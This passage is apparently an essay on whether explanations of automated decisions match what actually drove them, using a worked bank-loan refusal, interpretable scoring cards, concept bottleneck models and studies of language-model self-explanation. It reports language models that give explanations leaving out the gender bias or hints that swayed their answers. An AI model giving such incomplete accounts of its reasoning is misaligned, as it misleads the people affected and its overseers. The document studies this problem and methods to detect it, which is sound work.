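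In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) applies the point to science. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen had objected that nobody can guarantee that an opaque classifier uses only the relevant features. Peters answers that nobody can guarantee this of a human scientist either, since irrelevant features can influence scientists without their knowledge. People can still have good grounds for trusting a scientist's classifications.

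Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022). They argue that explaining an algorithm's decision in terms of beliefs and aims is sometimes not enough, and that people then need to know more about how the algorithm works. Automated transport is one of the areas they have in mind. If a self-driving car drives through a stop sign, an engineer needs to know what to repair, and hearing that the car "believed" the road was clear doesn't help her much.

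People and models differ in other ways. Someone watching a loan officer can guess fairly well what might sway her, because they have similar minds. Few people would have guessed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow. A prejudiced officer harms only the applicants she deals with, whereas the bank's flag adds 1.5 to the sum for every applicant in a marked postcode.

The experiments give little support to the idea that a good justification is enough. They show that people can give, and believe, sensible reasons that played no part in what they did. This is a reason to check human decisions more carefully, as examiners do when they mark papers without seeing the names, rather than a reason to check machines less.

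In US lending, the formal standard is the same for formulas and loan officers. Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal in either case. Nobody can rerun an officer's interview with the applicant's accent changed, but the bank can rerun A's application without the flag in seconds. It can hardly refuse to do so on the grounds that the same test is impossible with its staff.

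## Tying the rationale to the computation

The bank can test A's refusal in seconds, but her letter improves only if someone runs the test and writes down the result. Some designs try to make the text depend on the decision procedure, or the procedure on the text, so that the two are less likely to diverge. Another option is to write two texts instead of one.

### Models people can follow

If a model is simple enough, its computation can serve as the rationale, which is why Rudin prefers such models to black boxes. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson say that people should always try to build an interpretable model as accurate as the black box for high-stakes decisions. They complain that most people never try, and note that machine learning developed on low-stakes problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single mistake matters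 little.

Scoring systems are among the simplest models of this kind. Rudin and Berk Ustun developed an algorithm that picks a few facts and gives each a whole number of points. One system it produced estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again.

| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more previous arrests | 1 |
| Five or more previous arrests | 1 more |
| A previous arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
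| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The logistic function turns the total into a risk,

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{points} - 1)}},$$

so one point means 50 per cent and two points mean 73.1 per cent. A man released at 22 with three ordinary arrests has two points. If the prison has recorded an arrest that never happened, he can find the error and work out whether it affected his score. Glenn Rodríguez couldn't do that with COMPAS.

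The bank's formula converts exactly into a card like this. Multiplying it by ten gives 8 points for each missed payment, 3 for every ten percentage points of debt ratio and 15 for a marked postcode, and the bank refuses applicants who score above 22. A has 8 + 12 + 15 = 35 points, and without the postcode she would have had 20.

The design guarantees that an accurate account exists, but not that the applicant sees it. To get the benefit of a simple model, the bank would have to send A the completed card. The card also doesn't improve the grounds for the decision, although A can easily object to a line reading "marked postcode: 15 points".

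On data in tables, simple models are often only slightly less accurate than complex ones, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), by Kruschel and others, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so a person can inspect the curves one at a time. The study found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability across 68,500 training runs. But better black-box models could increase the difference in accuracy again. Also in 2025, Hollmann and others reported that TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, clearly beat earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

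The objection is much stronger for text. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, which made the circuits for simple tasks far easier to read. The sparser models were less capable for their size, and the researchers hadn't found a way to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Models used for writing and reasoning have thousands of times as many. Size is also a problem with tabular data, since few applicants could follow an additive model with 200 curves.

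### Concepts that carry something else

For images, a developer can make only the last step simple. In the *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and others described in 2020, one network predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a second model predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the first network gets the wing colour wrong, a birdwatcher can correct it and see whether the predicted species changes.

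The best version misclassified about 20 per cent of photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. On X-rays of arthritic knees, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network. People had to label the training images with the concepts, which is expensive. The first network also remains a black box, so the account doesn't cover how it decided that, for example, the wing is black.

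A more serious problem is that a concept's score can carry information its name doesn't suggest. Suppose the bank trains such a model on applicants' covering letters, and one concept is "steady income", scored from 0 to 1. If the postcode helps to predict past defaults, training both parts together may teach the first network to lower this score for marked addresses. It might give A 0.4 but give an otherwise identical applicant with an unmarked address 0.7. The bank would then tell A that it refused her because her income was unsteady. The second model did use that score, but the score partly measures her address.

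Mahinpei and others demonstrated this kind of leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. They used only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. A second model could still use the concept scores to tell odd digits from even ones much better than chance, even though the concepts should have been useless.

Rounding each score to yes or no removes some of the hidden information but usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate. It would erase a shift from 0.7 to 0.6, but A's shift from 0.7 to 0.4 would still turn a yes into a no. If the first network is trained separately, only to match people's labels, it is no longer rewarded for encoding the postcode in its scores, unless the postcode influenced the people who labelled the letters. To check for that, the bank would have to change the address in a letter and see whether the "steady income" score changes,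 so it still has to search for drivers.

### Deleting what the rationale leaves out

A language model's explanation may omit a factor that affected its answer. A developer can delete the factor and ask again instead of correcting the explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this, called the removal wrapper.

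An earlier experiment by Matton and others illustrates the problem. GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. In 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations often cited the candidates' skills and ages, but never their gender.

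The wrapper works in four steps.

1. A second language model lists the separate pieces of information in the question, such as gender, age and skills.
2. The first model answers and explains its answer, and the second model marks which pieces the explanation credits.
3. The second model rewrites the question without the uncredited pieces.
4. The first model answers the shortened question in a fresh conversation, and the user receives only this answer and its explanation.

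*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) also masks parts of an input, to find the passages that support a trained classifier's output. Luo and colleagues go further and base the decision on the shortened input.

Suppose a language model behaves exactly like the bank's formula and attributes its refusal of A to her missed payment and debt. The wrapper deletes the postcode, the score falls to 0.450, and A gets the loan. C's score would be 0.731, so the model would still refuse her, but the letter about her missed payment and debt would now be complete.

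The same mechanism can do damage when an explanation omits a legitimate factor. If the model explained B's refusal by the missed payment alone, the wrapper would delete the debt, B's score would drop from 0.599 to 0.198, and the bank would lend to somebody whose debts it considers too high. Luo and colleagues observe that hidden factors are often ones that shouldn't count. That holds for gender in hiring, but a hasty explanation can also leave out factors that should count.

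Completeness is guaranteed only if the second model works correctly and the new explanation attributes the decision to the same information as the first. The wrapper also treats pieces of information as independent, a limitation that Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Deleting a postcode achieves little if the street name stays in the file.

They first tested the wrapper on factual questions followed by a remark such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options." The table compares the wrapper with no treatment and with an instruction to ignore the user's opinion.

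| Measure | Model | No treatment | Instruction | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of influential hints mentioned | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.225 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 0.120 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Correlation between a factor's effect and how often explanations credit it | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |
| Simulatability gain | Qwen3.5-9B | −0.083 | −0.025 | 0.211 |
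| | Gemma-4-12B | −0.190 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

The perfect scores in the first two rows are true by construction, as Luo and colleagues say, because the wrapper deletes every hint that the explanation doesn't credit. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) also cautions against relying on hint tests alone, partly because models mention hints far more often when they have more room to write. The correlations are less impressive than they look because each question had only two factors, the question itself and the hint, so deleting most of the hints was bound to make the two measures agree. The simulatability gains are better evidence, since they test whether explanations help another model predict answers, but their confidence intervals extend to zero.

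A harder test used 100 questions designed to bring out social bias, such as which of two women, one of whom uses a wheelchair, knew her material. The correlation rose from 0.622 to 0.819 for Gemma-4-12B, from 0.733 to 0.803 for Qwen3.5-27B, and barely at all for Qwen3.5-9B. The intervals were wide and overlapping. For Qwen3.5-27B, the number of hidden factors fell from 12 to 6. Qwen3.5-9B tended to cite different factors each time it answered the same question, so the wrapper deleted different things each time and created about as many hidden factors as it removed.

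The wrapper does not address unsound explanations, so Luo and colleagues combined it with an older method that splits a question into parts and answers each part separately. For Qwen3.5-27B, the combination cut unsound factors from 25 to 12.

### Contradicting the explanation

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, leave the answer alone and improve the explanation. They reason that if an explanation is faithful, contradicting it should change the model's prediction. The earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), expresses this as a score,

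$$S = f(X) - f(X \mid \neg E),$$

where *f*(*X*) is the model's output for the question *X*, and the second term is its output when the prompt also contains the opposite of the explanation *E*. Asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, a model answers no. The explanation is that similar poles push each other away. When the prompt claims that similar poles attract, the model answers yes, so the explanation gets a high score.

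A second language model writes the explanation, receives a score for it, and writes another. In the 2024 experiments, this process stopped when the answer flipped or after 20 rounds. The approach suits explanations that appeal to general knowledge. The erasure tests can't handle these because the knowledge isn't stated in the question, so there are no words to erase.

FaithLM optimizes this contrary-hint score. Chuang and colleagues argue from a theoretical analysis that it is a sound estimator of faithfulness, but it seems to measure something weaker. A model might have answered "no" because it had seen the magnet question many times in training, without using any rule about poles. It could still change its answer when the prompt asserts a false rule, because it tends to accept what the prompt says. The score shows that the claim can influence the model's answer, but not whether it influenced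 the original one.

A circular explanation should also do well. The opposite of "refusal is the right decision" is "approval is the right decision", which would probably change many models' decisions. In the experiments, optimization made the explanations more like human ones, so the search doesn't seem to have favoured empty statements. But this resemblance is only evidence of plausibility. For A, an optimized explanation might cite her debt, because a model told that her debt is unusually low could well approve her.

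### Training a model to report on itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model to record what affected its outputs. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the results in words, while the original stayed fixed.

Two of their three tasks check the answers against interventions. In one, the researchers patched activity from a different prompt into Qwen3-8B, and the trained copy had to say whether the output would change and to what. In the other, they deleted a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question, and the copy had to say the same two things. The table gives the share of answers that got both right.

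| Who predicts Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Patching | Deleting a hint |
|---|---|---|
| A trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the same training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

On hints, the copy led the outsider by 25 points, far more than the slight advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for ordinary self-explanations. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time, although about half of the answers did change. It apparently needed training before it could report a hint's influence.

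The third task was to describe what an internal feature responds to, for example "city names". A language model compared each description with an existing label, and a simulator tested how well the description predicted when the feature was active. Neither check involved changing the feature to see how it affected the output. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for descriptions of its own features, compared with 58.5 for copying the label of the most similar known feature. But Llama-3-8B, an older and closely related model, scored 77.0 for descriptions of the same features. Li and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from having similar internal activity, which a closely related model can have too.

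If the refused applicant asks whether the decision would change without her postcode, the bank can get a prediction from a trained report, which might be wrong in one case out of six, or it can delete the postcode and run the model again. Both take about one run, so the trained report saves little work here. It saves more when the experiment takes a lot of computation, as patching does, or when somebody needs thousands of feature descriptions. Li and colleagues write that anyone using such reports for high-stakes purposes must always validate them with more rigorous techniques.

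Training may also be unable to bring out a driver that the model doesn't represent in a form it can put into words. Researchers at Anthropic studied that form in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which measures how a small change in the layer's activity *h* at position *t* affects the final layer at that position or a later one, *t*′, averaged over a thousand prompts. Applying this to the model's current activity gives a ranked list of words it is disposed to say, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

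When the researchers blocked these representations, the model still wrote fluently and, according to Anthropic, could still recall simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So the representations affect some kinds of output. Establishing that a particular word on the list drove a particular decision would take a separate intervention on that word in that case. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers call it approximate and incomplete.

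Most of the model's processing lies outside this set of representations. If a language model marked A down because of a quick association with her address, that association might never reach the representations the model can report on. An honest report would then leave it out, and the ranked list of words might too.

The same researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the implanted representations largely undid the improvement. Like the removal wrapper, this training brings the model's behaviour closer to what it says. Li and colleagues also suggest training in this direction. A bank might teach its model to state, when asked, that postcodes don't count, and the model might then rely on them less. But the statement itself wouldn't be evidence of that,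 since the bank trained the model to make it.

### Two documents for one refusal

The bank could also keep the report and the argument apart. One document would state what drove the decision and contain only claims that somebody has tested. The other would argue that the decision was right, under a heading that makes clear it isn't a report. For A, the first might read:

> Our model based this decision on three facts: one missed payment, a debt ratio of 0.4 and an address in a postcode we have marked as risky. It scored you 0.786, and we refuse above 0.5. When we reran the model without the postcode mark, you scored 0.450, so we would have approved you. Removing only the missed payment (0.622) or only the debt (0.525) would not have changed the result, but removing both (0.332) would have.

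The second is harder to write, because the first has already told her that the bank lends to people with her record at other addresses:

> *Why we stand by this decision.* This is an argument for the refusal, not a description of how the model works. A missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.4 are reasons for caution. We would have accepted that risk if your postcode were unmarked, but borrowers in marked postcodes have defaulted more often than others with the same debts and payment record.

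A reviewer can check the two documents in different ways.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model used only three facts | Read the formula |
| Each score and result | Run the saved model on A's saved file |
| The bank accepts the same record elsewhere | Search past approvals |
| Similar borrowers in marked postcodes default more often | Compare repayment records for matched borrowers |
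| This makes it fair to count her address | Find out what the mark stands in for, then judge the argument and the law |

The bank would probably do badly on the fourth check. Under its formula, it refuses everyone in a marked postcode who has missed a payment, so it has made no loans to people like A since adopting the formula and has no recent repayment records for them. Its claim must be based on older loans, or on borrowers in marked postcodes who had never missed a payment, and the reviewer can ask which.

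Separate documents also make it easier to notice when an argument leaves out the factor that determined the decision. If the second document cited only the missed payment and the debt, A could see from the first that these were not enough, alone or together, at an unmarked address. She could raise that objection without access to the model. Since the second document makes no claim about the computation, a loan officer, a lawyer or a language model can write it without pretending to have looked inside the model.

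Most of the work is in the testing. The bank has to keep the exact version of the model and the file it used. No single change would reverse C's refusal, so the bank also has to test combinations of changes. Otherwise, the first document will misleadingly suggest that nothing mattered. A model with a hundred factors has too many combinations to test them all, so the document should list the tests the bank ran.

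Labels may not be enough either. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people thought an argument written by a different model helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. An applicant who reads only the second document could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to put the tested statement first.
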